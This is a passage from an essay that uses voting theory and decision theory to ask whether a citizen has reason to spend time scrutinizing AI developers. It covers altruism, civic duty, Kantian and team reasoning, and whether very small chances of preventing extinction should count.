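But she might not act cautiously on what she learned. If her company could earn her millions by taking a 1 percent risk, her own stake of 100,000 dollars would not stop her, though a rich person would probably put a higher price on her life. In his slides, Jones considers an AI that would raise economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. A person with a fairly mild aversion to risk would accept up to a 33 percent chance of extinction in return for that growth, while a more risk-averse person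 would accept 2 percent at most. Jones wonders in passing whether entrepreneurs are among the less risk-averse. If they are, a large personal stake may do the least to restrain the people with the most influence over AI.

### When knowledge about AI is useful to its owner

All of these calculations assume that the citizen can use what she learns only to change what happens to everyone. Tullock contrasted voting with buying a car. A buyer who chooses badly has to drive the car himself, so he has good reason to study before he buys. *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss*, a study of political ignorance, similarly argues that someone deciding whether to leave a place because of its policies has much more reason to learn about them than someone voting on them, because she alone decides whether she moves.

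Some knowledge about AI is useful in this way. If ten hours of reading gave a student a 5 percent chance of avoiding a career choice that would cost her 20,000 dollars, the reading would be worth 1,000 dollars to her. Her influence over her own career is large, and it doesn't shrink as the population grows. But she needs to know which tasks AI will take over and how soon, and that overlaps only partly with what a citizen would need to know to judge whether a developer tests its systems properly.

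Knowledge about disasters that some people survive can be valuable too. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that someone uses AI to create a pandemic that kills one person in ten. The citizen's risk of dying is then 0.1 percent, and her expected stake is 10,000 dollars. If a good respirator and a month's supply of food would cut that risk by a tenth, they are worth 1,000 dollars to her. Her e for this precaution is 0.1, ten million times the figure for her letter to a legislator, because they protect her whatever everyone else does. She might also keep some cash and water at home in case an AI-assisted cyberattack interrupted payments or the water supply.

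A citizen can do almost nothing to protect herself from extinction. If a precaution saved her, the catastrophe would not have killed everyone, and no country she could move to would be outside its reach. She could still use her knowledge to plan her life. Caplan imagines someone who believes the world will end tomorrow, so he quits his job and empties his bank account. If he is wrong, he wakes up unemployed and broke, so this mistaken belief about extinction would hurt him. But a 1 percent risk calls for only slight changes of plan. It makes a dollar saved for the years after the danger worth about 1 percent less, which is little reason to stop saving for retirement. A 50 percent risk would call for considerable changes, and a selfish person would have good reason to find out which figure was closer to the truth.

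She could also bet on her view. She couldn't collect after extinction, so she would have to take the money now and promise to repay more if humanity survived. Betting and saving less both reward her for forecasting the risk well, but neither gives her a reason to reduce it. These private uses can therefore make it rational for her to learn about AI, while writing to a legislator about it remains irrational on selfish grounds.

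### How much rests on self-interest

The selfish calculation would rule out much more than scrutiny of AI developers. If people considered only how their own participation would affect their own lives, very few would spend an hour going to the polls and nobody would join a dangerous revolution, yet millions vote and people do join revolutions.

Caplan treats the poll taxes that American states once charged as evidence that voters know how little a single vote matters. The taxes significantly reduced turnout, and he guesses that a tax of a couple of hundred dollars would cut turnout in a presidential election from 50 percent to 5 percent. This suggests that few people think they will decide the result. But if it takes a couple of hundred dollars to keep most voters at home, many of them must value voting at tens of dollars or more, which is thousands of times the expected value of a one in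 100 million chance of gaining 100,000 dollars. The arithmetic for a selfish citizen is sound, but personal benefit from the result can't be the only reason people vote. They may also enjoy voting, feel that they ought to, or care what the result does to other people.

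## The case that concern for others or civic duty makes scrutiny reasonable

A person who votes to help others has a far better reason to vote than one who votes to help himself, and the same may be true of scrutiny. The citizen who would gain a tenth of a cent from her ten hours of scrutiny might still think them worthwhile if she gives even a little weight to the millions of people who would die alongside her. Other defenders of scrutiny think that she has a duty to act regardless of how much influence she has, or that she should do whatever she would want everyone to do.

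### Why a large electorate does not dilute the benefit to others

Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, worked out what happens when a voter counts other people's gains as well as her own. If her vote decides the election, it is worth

**own gain + a × N × average gain per citizen**

N is the number of citizens, and a is the weight she gives a stranger's gain compared with an equal gain of her own. Voting is worth this sum multiplied by the chance that her vote decides the result.

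That chance shrinks as the electorate grows. Suppose one candidate's share will fall somewhere between 47 and 53 percent, with every value equally likely. If n people vote, that range contains about 0.06n possible counts, and only one of them is a tie. The chance of a tie is therefore about 17 divided by n, so doubling the electorate halves it. But doubling the population also doubles the number of people who gain if the better candidate wins. The two changes cancel, so the expected benefit to others is about the same in a large country as in a small one. Her own gain doesn't grow with the population, so its expected value is close to zero in a large election.

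Their worked example assumes that the race is expected to be about this close and that the better candidate is worth 10 dollars to each citizen. A vote then brings other people 250 dollars on average, which fits a country with three citizens for every two voters. A voter who gives strangers a tenth of the weight she gives herself would value this at 25 dollars, and should vote if voting costs her less. A purely selfish voter with 10,000 dollars at stake would gain less than ten cents on average. *Counting how votes count*, in Science News, makes the same argument with larger numbers. If the right result is worth 100 dollars to each of 300 million Americans and a vote has one chance in 10 million of deciding it, the vote is worth 3,000 dollars to the country. The chance is much smaller in a state that one party is sure to win.

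Edlin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to becoming informed, which they think is rational in a large election only to the extent that voters are not selfish. So Downs was right that a self-interested voter has no reason to study, but he did not show that this is true of voters who care about the country.

Their model also explains why turnout neither collapses nor reaches 100 percent. Each vote is more likely to decide the result when fewer people vote, so low turnout gives others a reason to come and high turnout leads some to stay at home. In the model, the importance of an election can vary more than tenfold while turnout stays between roughly 20 and 80 percent. Scrutiny of AI developers may lack this feedback, because a legislator may find the first letter about AI easier to ignore than the hundredth.

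Edlin and colleagues cite the 2001 British Election Study as evidence that people vote for social reasons. Only 25 percent of respondents thought political activity was a good way to get benefits for themselves and their families, while 66 percent thought it was a good way to help groups such as pensioners and disabled people. Voters' choices follow their views of what is good for the country more closely than their own finances. Supporters of a third party in Britain often switch to one of the two leading candidates, which makes sense only if they care who wins. American turnout is highest in presidential elections, where a selfish voter has the least chance of affecting the result.

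Edlin and colleagues acknowledge that much of this evidence concerns how people vote, not whether they vote. They also acknowledge that a psychological account based on publicity could explain turnout just as well, since presidential elections get the most publicity. Morris Fiorina, a political scientist at Stanford, told Science News that people who vote to affect the outcome are deluding themselves and that most people vote for the satisfaction of it. Edlin replied that voting in the hope of affecting the outcome is reasonable whatever most voters' motives are. Fiorina may well be right about the motives, but Edlin's point is the relevant one for a citizen asking whether she has a good reason to act.

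### The citizen's calculation with other people included

For the citizen deciding whether to scrutinize AI developers, the test becomes

**e × p × L × (1 + aN) > c**

The 1 stands for her own loss and aN for the losses of N other people, where a is the weight she gives each person's loss. We again assume e is 1 in 100 million. A vote has about that much influence if its chance of deciding the election is 1 in 10 million and the better candidate would remove a tenth of the risk.

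Her own expected gain is still a tenth of a cent, but 340 million Americans each gain the same, for a total of 340,000 dollars. She has one chance in 10 billion of preventing 340 million deaths, which is an expected 0.034 lives saved. This calculation assumes, as the philosopher Derek Parfit held, that chances this small still count when enough people are at stake. To cover the 300-dollar cost, she needs to value a stranger's gain about 0.0009 times as much as her own. Someone with that weighting would give up a dollar only if it brought other people more than 1,100 dollars in benefits, so she need not be unusually generous.

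The required weight rises as her influence falls.

| Individual influence (e) | Expected benefit to Americans | Weight on each stranger needed to cover 300 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 34 million dollars | 1 in 113,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 340,000 dollars | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 34,000 dollars | 1 in 113 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 3,400 dollars | 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 340 dollars | 88 percent |
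| 1 in 1 trillion | 34 dollars | More than 1 |

Concern for others makes the test much easier to pass, but if her influence, e, is below about 1 in 113 billion, even a person who cares about every American as much as herself should spend her ten hours on something else.

If she also counts people abroad, valuing each of the world's 8 billion lives at the same 10 million dollars, each weight in the table falls by a factor of about 24. In the ordinary elections the model covers, the people who gain are mostly the people who vote, so more beneficiaries mean more voters and less influence for each. An AI catastrophe would also kill foreigners, who do not vote in American elections, so counting them raises the stakes without reducing her chance of deciding an election. A voter in Iceland has a much better chance of deciding an election than an American, but Iceland's government can do little about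 American or Chinese developers.

The probability of catastrophe can change an altruistic citizen's decision, although it could not change a selfish citizen's. For scrutiny to be rational, the citizen must give others' welfare a weight of about 1 in 113 if the risk is 0.1 percent, but only about 1 in 11,000 if it is 10 percent. Many people's weights might fall between these two, and for them better evidence about the risk could determine whether scrutiny is rational.

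A citizen who cares about others also loses more from the comfortable mistakes that Caplan described. If she gives strangers a thousandth of the weight she gives herself, wrongly believing that the developers have the danger under control loses her 340 dollars by her own values, compared with a tenth of a cent if she cares only about herself. Ten dollars' worth of comfort would outweigh the loss only if she gave strangers a weight of less than 1 in 34,000. But this can influence her only if she suspects the mistake, and someone who finds a belief comforting may not look for flaws in it.

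Extinction suits this argument better than most political issues because hardly anyone would gain from it. Suppose a tax reform gives 100 dollars each to 51 percent of citizens and takes 100 dollars from each of the rest. The average gain is only 2 dollars, so an altruistic voter has little reason to vote for it. Extinction has no such offsetting gains, because it would kill her, her neighbours and her political opponents.

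But measures against the risk also leave some people worse off. A rule that cut a 1 percent risk by a tenth would be worth 10,000 dollars to each person, but if it also delayed useful medicines and so cost each person 4,000 dollars, the net gain would be 6,000 dollars. The required weight would then rise by two-thirds, to about 1 in 680. If the rule cost more than it was worth, an altruistic citizen should oppose it.

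### Limits to concern, other good causes and disagreement

The formula assumes that a citizen cares twice as much about twice as many deaths. Edlin and colleagues recognize that it may be controversial to suppose individual voters pursue such a total, and many people's feelings clearly don't work that way. Suppose her concern grows only with the square root of the number of people affected. Even if she cared about one stranger as much as herself, she would care only about 18,000 times as much about 340 million people, and her ten hours would be worth 18 dollars to her. If she also valued 20 family members and friends as highly as herself, their safety would add two cents to that value.

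One reply is that her feelings are a poor guide to what she values. Each victim loses as much in a large catastrophe as in a small one, and if she could save either one million people or two million, she would surely save the two million. That choice shows that the number matters to her, but not that it matters in strict proportion. The reply should persuade someone who already thinks that strangers' lives have equal value and has noticed that her sympathy doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. It gives no reason to care to someone who has thought about it and doesn't, and nothing in the formula makes that person irrational.

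A citizen who cares about strangers may find better ways to help them than scrutinizing AI developers. In *The Paradox of Voting*, Steelman rejects a moral duty to vote because a single vote almost certainly won't affect anyone's well-being. He suggests spending the hour on volunteer work instead, where the payoff will almost certainly be higher. Like Downs, he overlooks that a small chance of affecting very many people can be worth more than a certainty of helping a few. But he is right to compare voting with other ways of helping. An altruist should likewise weigh scrutiny against the good she could otherwise do with the time, which may be worth far more to her than 30 dollars an hour.

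Suppose that a charity can save a life for 5,000 dollars. If she worked for those ten hours instead and donated the 300 dollars she earned, she would save 0.06 of a life on average. Scrutiny would save 0.034 if she counts only Americans, which is less than the donation. If she counts everyone in the world, scrutiny would save 0.8, more than ten times as much as the donation. But if her influence is 1 in a billion, it would save 0.08, only slightly more than the donation. So whether the objection holds depends on her influence, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. The objection is also weaker for someone who can't earn extra money in the evenings, or who will vote anyway and needs only an hour to compare what the candidates have said about AI.

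Two citizens may care equally about others but disagree about which policy would help. One may favour strict rules at home, while the other fears that such rules would let less careful developers abroad take the lead. If they write opposing letters, the letters may cancel out. Edlin and colleagues allow for such disagreement, since their voters hold competing views of the common good and each can reasonably vote for the one she believes in.

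She should still discount for the chance that she is wrong. If she is 60 percent confident that her policy helps and thinks it would otherwise do equal harm, her expected benefit is only a fifth of what it would be if she were sure. The 340,000 dollars becomes 68,000, and the weight she needs rises to about 1 in 230. At 50 percent confidence, the expected benefit is zero. This fits the model's prediction that voters who feel certain which candidate is better will turn out at higher rates. But people who feel certain can still be wrong, and the risk of pushing the wrong way is serious on such a technical subject, which gives an altruist a reason to study it before she writes.

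### Duty as a reason to act

The political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook offered a different explanation of voting in 1968. They began with Downs's account, in which the reward of voting, R, is the chance of deciding the election, P, times the benefit of the better result, B, minus the cost, C. Then they added a term, D:

**R = PB − C + D**

D stands for the satisfaction a voter gets from doing her civic duty and from such things as affirming her loyalty to a party (Wikisum's *Riker and Ordeshook*, a set of graduate students' notes, describes the components). P does not multiply D, so she has the satisfaction of doing her duty even if her candidate loses by ten million votes.

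Downs also mentioned duty, but he treated it as a long-term investment in preserving democracy. As Wikisum points out, that version fails for the same reason as the selfish one, since a single vote is no more likely to save democracy than to decide an election. According to Sanders (1980), *On the Costs, Utilities and Simple Joys of Voting*, Riker and Ordeshook avoided this problem by treating duty as a satisfaction the voter gets immediately from voting.

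They tested the equation on surveys from three presidential elections, comparing groups of people who were alike on its other terms. Turnout was higher among people with a stronger sense of duty in 28 of 30 comparisons, and among people who cared more about the result in all 18. It was also higher among people who expected a close race in 15 of 18, but those differences were extremely small.

Sanders repeated the exercise with 1,734 respondents from 1972 and added a measure of how burdensome voting was, based on income, education, rural residence and a recent move. Turnout was about 12 percentage points higher on average among people with a sense of duty. It rose by about the same amount with each step up in how much people cared about the result, and fell by about 9 points with each step up in burden. It was less than 2 points higher among people who expected a close race. Her measure of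 duty was crude, since it relied on whether people agreed that someone who doesn't care about the result shouldn't vote. But the small effect of closeness counts against the view that voters multiply a social benefit by their chance of deciding the election. A tie is many times more likely in a close race than in a landslide, so voters who reasoned this way should respond strongly to closeness. Edlin and colleagues point to other studies in which close elections bring out more voters, and they note that duty alone would not explain why.

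The usual complaint about D is that it makes the theory empty, because any decision to vote or stay at home can be explained by saying the person had enough D or too little. Defenders compare D with hunger, which everyone accepts as an explanation of why people go to restaurants. The comparison is fair as long as researchers measure duty separately from turnout, as these surveys tried to. Duty also doesn't explain why some voters desert a hopeless candidate for a less attractive one who might win, since a person who votes only to do her duty can vote for anyone.

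For scrutiny, the citizen can add D to her side of the inequality and act if

**e × p × L + D > c**

Because the first term is a tenth of a cent, D would have to be worth almost all of the 300 dollars. Caplan's guess about poll taxes suggested that many voters value voting at tens of dollars or more. If a citizen felt 60 dollars' worth of duty towards AI policy, that would cover two hours of their time. Most people learn as children that good citizens vote, but few learn that good citizens read about how AI systems are tested. Even the ordinary duty to vote can be satisfied without knowing anything about the candidates.

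D also doesn't connect her decision with the danger. If she feels a duty to watch powerful companies, the equation gives her as much reason to watch a developer that might only overcharge her as one that might kill everyone. The possible catastrophe strengthens her reason only if it strengthens her sense of duty. It may well do so, but Riker and Ordeshook's theory doesn't explain why it should.

### Asking what everyone should do

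Many people defend voting by asking what would happen if nobody voted. The usual answer, given in a Liberty Fund essay on the paradox of voting (2023), is that democracy would collapse. The usual reply is that one person staying home will not cause everyone else to stay home. Defenders of the argument therefore have to explain why a person should choose as if she were choosing for everybody.

The economist John Roemer has tried to turn the question into an exact theory. His paper *How we cooperate … perhaps* (2015) contrasts two ways of deciding. In ordinary reasoning, a person takes what others do as fixed and asks what is best for her. In what Roemer calls Kantian reasoning, she asks which action she would most like everyone to take. The name comes from Immanuel Kant's rule that one should act only as one could wish everyone to act. Neither kind of reasoning requires her to care about anyone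 else. For example, two hunters may cooperate only because each wants to eat and neither can catch a deer alone.

Following Roemer, a Kantian citizen asks what she would gain if everyone spent the money. Jones's planner asks the same question, so the size of the population goes back into Jones's equations. The citizen should therefore pay her 300 dollars only if the joint return is greater than that. That holds for the 1,200 dollars that Jones's model gives, but not for the corrected 120.

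As a Kantian, she likewise needs only to believe that ten hours from every American would together remove 0.3 percent of the risk, not that her own ten hours would. That is easy to believe, although she might not want everyone to do the same thing. If 10,000 well-informed letters would achieve as much as 340 million, she would prefer that most people not spend the time. Roemer's theory allows for this, because in some games the best common rule is for each player to cooperate only with a certain probability.

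Roemer (2018) lists voting, recycling and tipping as examples of this way of deciding. In the earlier paper, he argues that people recycle even though one household's rubbish makes no difference and nobody punishes those who don't. He rejects the explanation that they do it for the warm feeling, which he regards as a by-product of acting fairly.

Roemer also finds some support in an experiment in which one student could send money to another. The experimenters increased whatever was sent, and the second student decided how much to return. Selfish players would send nothing. In 11 of 34 games the first player sent everything, and in three of those the second returned exactly the amount that Kantian reasoning requires. Roemer concludes that he can't rule out a significant number of people reasoning this way. But a student who cared about fairness or expected a good return would also have sent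 everything.

Roemer thinks few people follow the rule unconditionally. Most need a common interest and trust that many others will do their part. Extinction creates as strong a common interest as any danger could, although people disagree about how likely it is and some earn their living from AI. When people differ, there is usually no single action that they would all most like everyone to take. Under Roemer's more general rule, a person increases her effort by a tenth only if she would want everyone to increase theirs by a tenth. Grillo (2020), who models voters with a moral rule of this kind, predicts higher turnout among those who feel more strongly. With AI, the most frightened citizens would presumably do most of the scrutinizing.

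Trust that others will act is harder to establish. Suppose every citizen would write to her legislator, but only after seeing that a tenth of her neighbours had done so. If nobody has written yet, nobody will, even though everyone is willing. Roemer uses the word "saints" for people who act without waiting for others, and thinks that nearly every successful case of this sort of cooperation needed some of them at the start. Recycling builds trust because people can see their neighbours' bins, but they can't see their neighbours reading about AI.

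A Kantian among selfish people also risks exploitation. In *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, Sloev and Lianos (2026) found that the danger depends on how she states her rule. They analyse two players who contribute to a shared good. Suppose each unit is worth 1 to each player, and contributing x units costs the contributor x²/2. Two selfish players contribute 1 unit each and get 1.5 each, while two Kantians contribute 2 each and get 2 each. If a Kantian meets a selfish player and imagines scaling both contributions up or down from zero, she contributes about 1.62. She then gets 1.31, less than the 1.5 she would get if she were selfish too, and her partner gets 2.12.

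The exploitation disappears if the Kantian scales only what each player gives beyond the selfish amount. Her selfish partner gives nothing extra to scale up, so she can't imagine that partner giving more, and she gives only the selfish amount herself. With another Kantian she can still reach the best result, and Sloev and Lianos show that her type would then survive in a mixed population. But this rule removes the reason for scrutiny where people are mostly apathetic. The selfish amount of scrutiny is zero, so a citizen who follows this rule among selfish neighbours does nothing. If she follows the other rule, she does more than her share while they benefit. Economists and philosophers still dispute whether Kantian reasoning is rational at all or depends on moral motives that the theory leaves out.

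Team reasoning starts from a similar idea but treats the group as the one deciding. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, describe a person who asks "What do we want?" and then what she should do to help achieve it. Their clearest case is a game in which two players each pick High or Low without talking. Each gets 2 if both pick High, 1 if both pick Low, and nothing if they differ. Virtually everyone picks High, but standard game theory can't explain why. High is best for a player only if she has a reason to expect the other to pick it, and the other player faces the same problem. Altruism doesn't explain the choice either, because the two always receive the same amount, so caring about the other player doesn't change which option is best. A player who asks what is best for the pair can immediately see that both should pick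 High.

This is good evidence that ordinary reasoning about individual choices leaves something out, but the citizen's problem is different because she can gain by free riding, whereas nobody in the High and Low game gains by deserting the team. Her situation resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Team reasoning recommends cooperation there too, provided each player knows the other is reasoning the same way.

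Team reasoning doesn't explain why a citizen should think of herself as part of the team. Gold and Colman examine attempts to prove that rationality requires her to, and find the problems "probably insuperable". They think morality is a more promising basis. If they are right, team reasoning will persuade a citizen who already feels that people facing extinction are in it together, but a selfish citizen can decline to reason this way without being irrational.

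A team reasoner who expects no one else to help makes much the same calculation as the altruist, because she in effect gives every other American the same weight as herself. The group still gains $340,000 from a letter that costs one member $300, so a person who wants what is best for the group should write it. If her influence were below 1 in 113 billion, the group would be better off if she didn't write it.

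### One's own choice as evidence about other people

A citizen might also reason that people like her tend to think as she does. Whether she decides to write is then evidence of whether thousands of similar people will, even though her decision doesn't cause theirs.

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) tested whether people reason this way. They first had 38 students hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. They told some students that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and told others the opposite. The students' tolerance changed in the direction they had been told was a sign of a long life, even though keeping an arm in cold water doesn't make people live longer.

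The second experiment asked 315 students about voting. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky* describes its imaginary country, where two parties had 4 million supporters each and another 4 million voters supported neither. Each student was asked to imagine supporting one of the parties. Some read that the two parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates and that the unaligned voters would decide the result. Others read that the unaligned voters would split evenly, so the party that brought out more of its supporters would win. A single vote had the same effect in both cases, but only in the second case could a student take her decision to vote as a sign that her party would win, since her fellow supporters might be deciding as she did.

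More students said they would vote in the second case. According to Wikisum, they were also more inclined to think that their decision would affect other supporters. Wikisum's main criticism is that people may not do in a real election what they say they would do in an imaginary one. The cold-water experiment is stronger in that respect because it measured what students did. Together, the two experiments make it likely that some people act in order to produce good signs, and this may be part of why people vote. Quattrone and Tversky called this reasoning an illusion, and experiments showing that people reason this way can't show that the reasoning is sound.

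Some philosophers would defend the students. According to evidential decision theory, a person should choose the act that would give her the best evidence of a good outcome, whether or not the act causes it. The selfish citizen's ten hours cost her 300 dollars and are worth a tenth of a cent to her, so she could justify them if her decision were a sign that about 300,000 other people would do the same. That is fewer than one person in a thousand in a country of 340 million. A sceptic will answer that her decision doesn't affect whether the others write, so she would save the 300 dollars by staying at home either way.

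Even if the citizen accepts the theory, her decision to write may add little to what she knows about similar people. Before she decides, she already knows that she worries about AI, has a free evening and feels inclined to write, and she can infer from those facts most of what her own case shows about others. The theory's reasoning also differs from the hope of setting an example. If she tells her friends about her letter and three of them write as well, she has caused those letters, so they count as part of her individual influence, e.

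## Whether very small chances of preventing a catastrophe should count

The altruistic citizen's reason to act depends on her one chance in 10 billion of preventing the catastrophe. Many people would say that a sensible person ignores a chance that small, whatever the stakes. If they are right, she doesn't have this reason to act, however many people she cares about.

Only an individual's chance of preventing the catastrophe is so small that ignoring it might be reasonable. The chance of the catastrophe itself is much larger. A 1 percent risk of death is not tiny, and people would not fly with an airline that crashed one flight in a hundred. A government that could remove a tenth of that risk would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, which is not tiny either.

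People sometimes ignore the larger probability as well. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) cites one experiment in which subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss, and another in which many respondents thought an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. Wilkinson infers that intuitions about small chances deserve little trust. The experiments show that people dismiss chances that are far too large to ignore, but they can't show that a chance of one in 10 billion matters.

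### Pascal's mugging

The best-known argument against taking tiny chances seriously is the story in Bostrom's (2009) *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon promises the philosopher Blaise Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, delivered by magic, if he hands over his wallet. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger can and will do this, which makes the expected gain 100 happy days. The money in the wallet is worth only one happy day to him, so he hands it over. If Pascal had named a smaller probability, the mugger could have promised more days to make up for it.

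The citizen is also asked to give up a little for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. But the people who ask for her ten hours can't raise the stake whenever she hesitates, and she has some evidence about the danger. Her chance is also a million times as large as Pascal's. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out another difference. However many people pay the mugger, the chance that any of them will be rewarded stays tiny, because either he has magical powers or he doesn't. But letters from ten million citizens are far more likely to prevent a catastrophe than a letter from one.

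The comparison is fairer if the citizen also counts everyone who might live in the distant future. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint because an everyday act has a tiny chance of affecting humanity's long-term future. If there could be enough future people, a chance far smaller than the citizen's chance of preventing a catastrophe could justify buying him the drink. Her calculation includes only people alive today, so it doesn't commit her to buying it.

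### Reasons to ignore tiny chances

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, which philosophers now call Nicolausian discounting. Its defenders need a threshold below which a probability counts as zero, and *Summary*, a blog post about one of Kosonen's papers, gives two historical proposals. Buffon chose one in 10,000 because that was a 56-year-old's chance of dying on a given day, a risk most people ignore. Condorcet chose one in 144,768 for a similar reason. The citizen's chance is a million times smaller than Buffon's threshold and about 70,000 times smaller than Condorcet's.

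However, people who ignore the risk of dying today still take into account the same risk repeated over a year. A daily risk of one in 10,000 adds up to about 3.6 percent over a year, and many of these people buy life insurance.

One of the two modern arguments for discounting that Wilkinson discusses comes from the philosopher Nicholas Smith. In his view, because people have limited time and can't calculate exact probabilities, any reasonable decision rule must allow a margin of error. Everyone agrees that a person may ignore an outcome with a probability of zero, so, Smith argues, she may also ignore one whose probability is close to zero. Wilkinson replies that this new rule would need a margin of error too. If she may ignore chances below one in a million, she may also ignore chances below two in a million, then three, and eventually everything. Smith seems to prefer a flexible threshold.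 When a decision has finitely many outcomes, that threshold can be set below the probability of the least likely one, and the citizen then could not ignore her chance of preventing a catastrophe.

Bradley Monton argues that maximizing expected value is a good policy for someone who faces similar gambles so often that gains and losses average out, but that people live only once, and one life is too short for this to happen with the tiniest chances. If the citizen spent ten hours on scrutiny every week for 50 years, with the same influence each time, she would still have only about one chance in 4 million of preventing the catastrophe.

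This argument is a good one for someone thinking about how her own life will go. But a selfish citizen already has sufficient reason not to act, and an altruist cares about how things go for everyone. Wilkinson replies that the state of the world depends on the choices of countless people, and when enough of them take tiny chances, some succeed. He grants that a person might still reasonably care about how much good she herself achieves. Such an altruist should prefer a donation that will almost certainly help somebody.

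### A limit on how much anything can matter

Pascal could also have refused to pay if his utility, the measure of how much he values an outcome, had an upper limit. More happy days would then have added almost nothing past some point. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory imply such a limit, so there is a reason to accept it apart from the mugging case.

Suppose no disaster can matter to the citizen more than 100,000 times as much as her own death. The ten hours are worth a tenth of a cent to her for her own sake, so they can be worth at most 100 dollars. Since they cost her 300 dollars, they are justified only if her limit is above 300,000 times her own death. If she instead has no limit and gives each of 340 million Americans a hundredth of the weight she gives herself, the catastrophe matters to her 3.4 million times as much as her own death, and the ten hours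 are worth 3,400 dollars.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, object that if there is a limit on how good the world can be, the value of helping people depends on remote events. If many wonderful things happened long ago in distant galaxies, the total value of the universe might already be close to its maximum. Greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would then add almost nothing, which is hard to believe. The objection has less force against someone who says only that there is a limit to how much she cares.

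### Deciding what to ignore

A person who ignores small probabilities also has to decide which probabilities this rule applies to. If she ignores unlikely outcomes, she can't ignore the catastrophe, because it has a 1 percent chance of happening. Her ten hours reduce that chance by one in 10 billion, and she still has to count that reduction.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a careful version called tail discounting. A person sets aside the best and worst possible outcomes if the chance of getting something at least that extreme is below her threshold, and uses them only to break ties. With Buffon's threshold, a 1 percent risk of extinction is too likely to set aside, so the altruistic citizen still values her ten hours at about 3,400 dollars. If she thought the risk was one in 20,000, she would set it aside. The threshold applies to p, not to e. Pruss (2022) proposes a similar trimming of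 unlikely extremes. He thinks it can answer what he considers the biggest objection to discounting, which is that small chances add up in a long enough run.

To dismiss her own influence, the citizen has to ignore unlikely *situations* instead, which Kosonen calls state discounting. There are three situations: the catastrophe happens whatever the citizen does, it is avoided whatever she does, or her act determines whether it happens. The last has a probability of one in 10 billion, so she leaves it out, and scrutiny becomes a waste of 300 dollars. Kosonen gives the example of a donor with 10,000 dollars. She estimates that the money would save about 2.5 lives if spent on malaria prevention, or lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in 10 billion if spent on AI safety. The citizen's ten hours would lower it by the same amount. Under state discounting, the donor should choose malaria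 prevention.

But the rule gives no reason to distinguish exactly three situations. AI could cause a catastrophe in thousands of ways and on any of thousands of days. If the citizen describes the possibilities in enough detail, each falls below the threshold, including every way she might be hit by a car. Kosonen considers grouping situations by how good their outcomes are, which seems less arbitrary, but finds that this can lead a person to choose the worse of two options.

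Her example involves two space programmes. Without either, humanity will survive for one billion years.

- Programme 1 has a 3 percent chance of extending this to two billion years and a 2 percent chance of extending it to five billion.
- Programme 2 has a 4 percent chance of two billion and a 1 percent chance of five billion.

The programmes have the same result in every case except one, which has a 1 percent probability. In that case Programme 1 gives five billion years and Programme 2 gives two billion, so Programme 1 is plainly better. Suppose a planner ignores any result with a probability of 2 percent or less. She drops the five-billion-year result from both programmes and averages what remains. Programme 1 then averages 1.03 billion years and Programme 2 averages 1.04 billion, so she chooses Programme 2.

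Barrington describes further problems with excluding unlikely situations in *Deontological decision theory* (2022). A person who does so is indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a risk of a bad outcome and the same risk of a far worse one. She would also refuse any bet on an excluded situation, even at excellent odds. Cibinel argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) that repairs don't help, because any precise procedure for choosing what to ignore either brings back the verdicts it was meant to avoid or produces circular preferences. These problems are serious for discounting as a general theory of rational choice. They are less serious for a busy person who uses it as a rule of thumb, but a rule of thumb can't show that the altruist's more careful calculation is wrong.

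### Chances that many people ignore together

Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, accepted that it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. But he asked whether a nuclear engineer would be irrational to think about the same chance of killing a million people, and observed that most of us don't believe so. He applied the reasoning to voting, where he thought a benevolent person should vote if the better candidate would bring Americans, on average, a net benefit more than half as great as the cost of voting. (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan's model of the altruistic voter has the same structure.)

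On average, the engineer's neglect would result in one death and the citizen's in 0.034 American deaths. These numbers are fairly close, but the two people have very different responsibilities. The engineer would help cause an accident that it is her job to prevent, while the citizen would only fail to prevent a disaster that other people caused. Parfit's example therefore supports his claim that tiny chances can matter, but it can't show that the citizen's duty is as strict as the engineer's.

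In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit listed ignoring small chances as one of five mistakes in moral mathematics and gave a second argument against it. Each of a reactor's many components might have a one-in-a-million chance of failing disastrously on a given day. If the designers ignored every chance that small, a disaster would come fairly soon. If there were a million such components and their failures were independent, the chance of a disaster on the first day would be 63 percent.

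Kosonen's version divides the choice among many people. An asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Many people each control a defence system that has a tiny chance of hitting the asteroid and costs a little to use. If enough of them try, one will probably succeed. But each person's own chance is below the threshold, so nobody tries and the asteroid hits. This differs from free riding because everyone may be perfectly altruistic. They all want the same thing, but by following the rule they all do worse by their own standards than if they had ignored it.

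The citizens' chances add up in a similar way. If their efforts don't interfere with one another, a million citizens with her influence would together reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in 10,000, which is Buffon's threshold. Ten million would reduce it by one in 1,000, from 1 percent to 0.9 percent.

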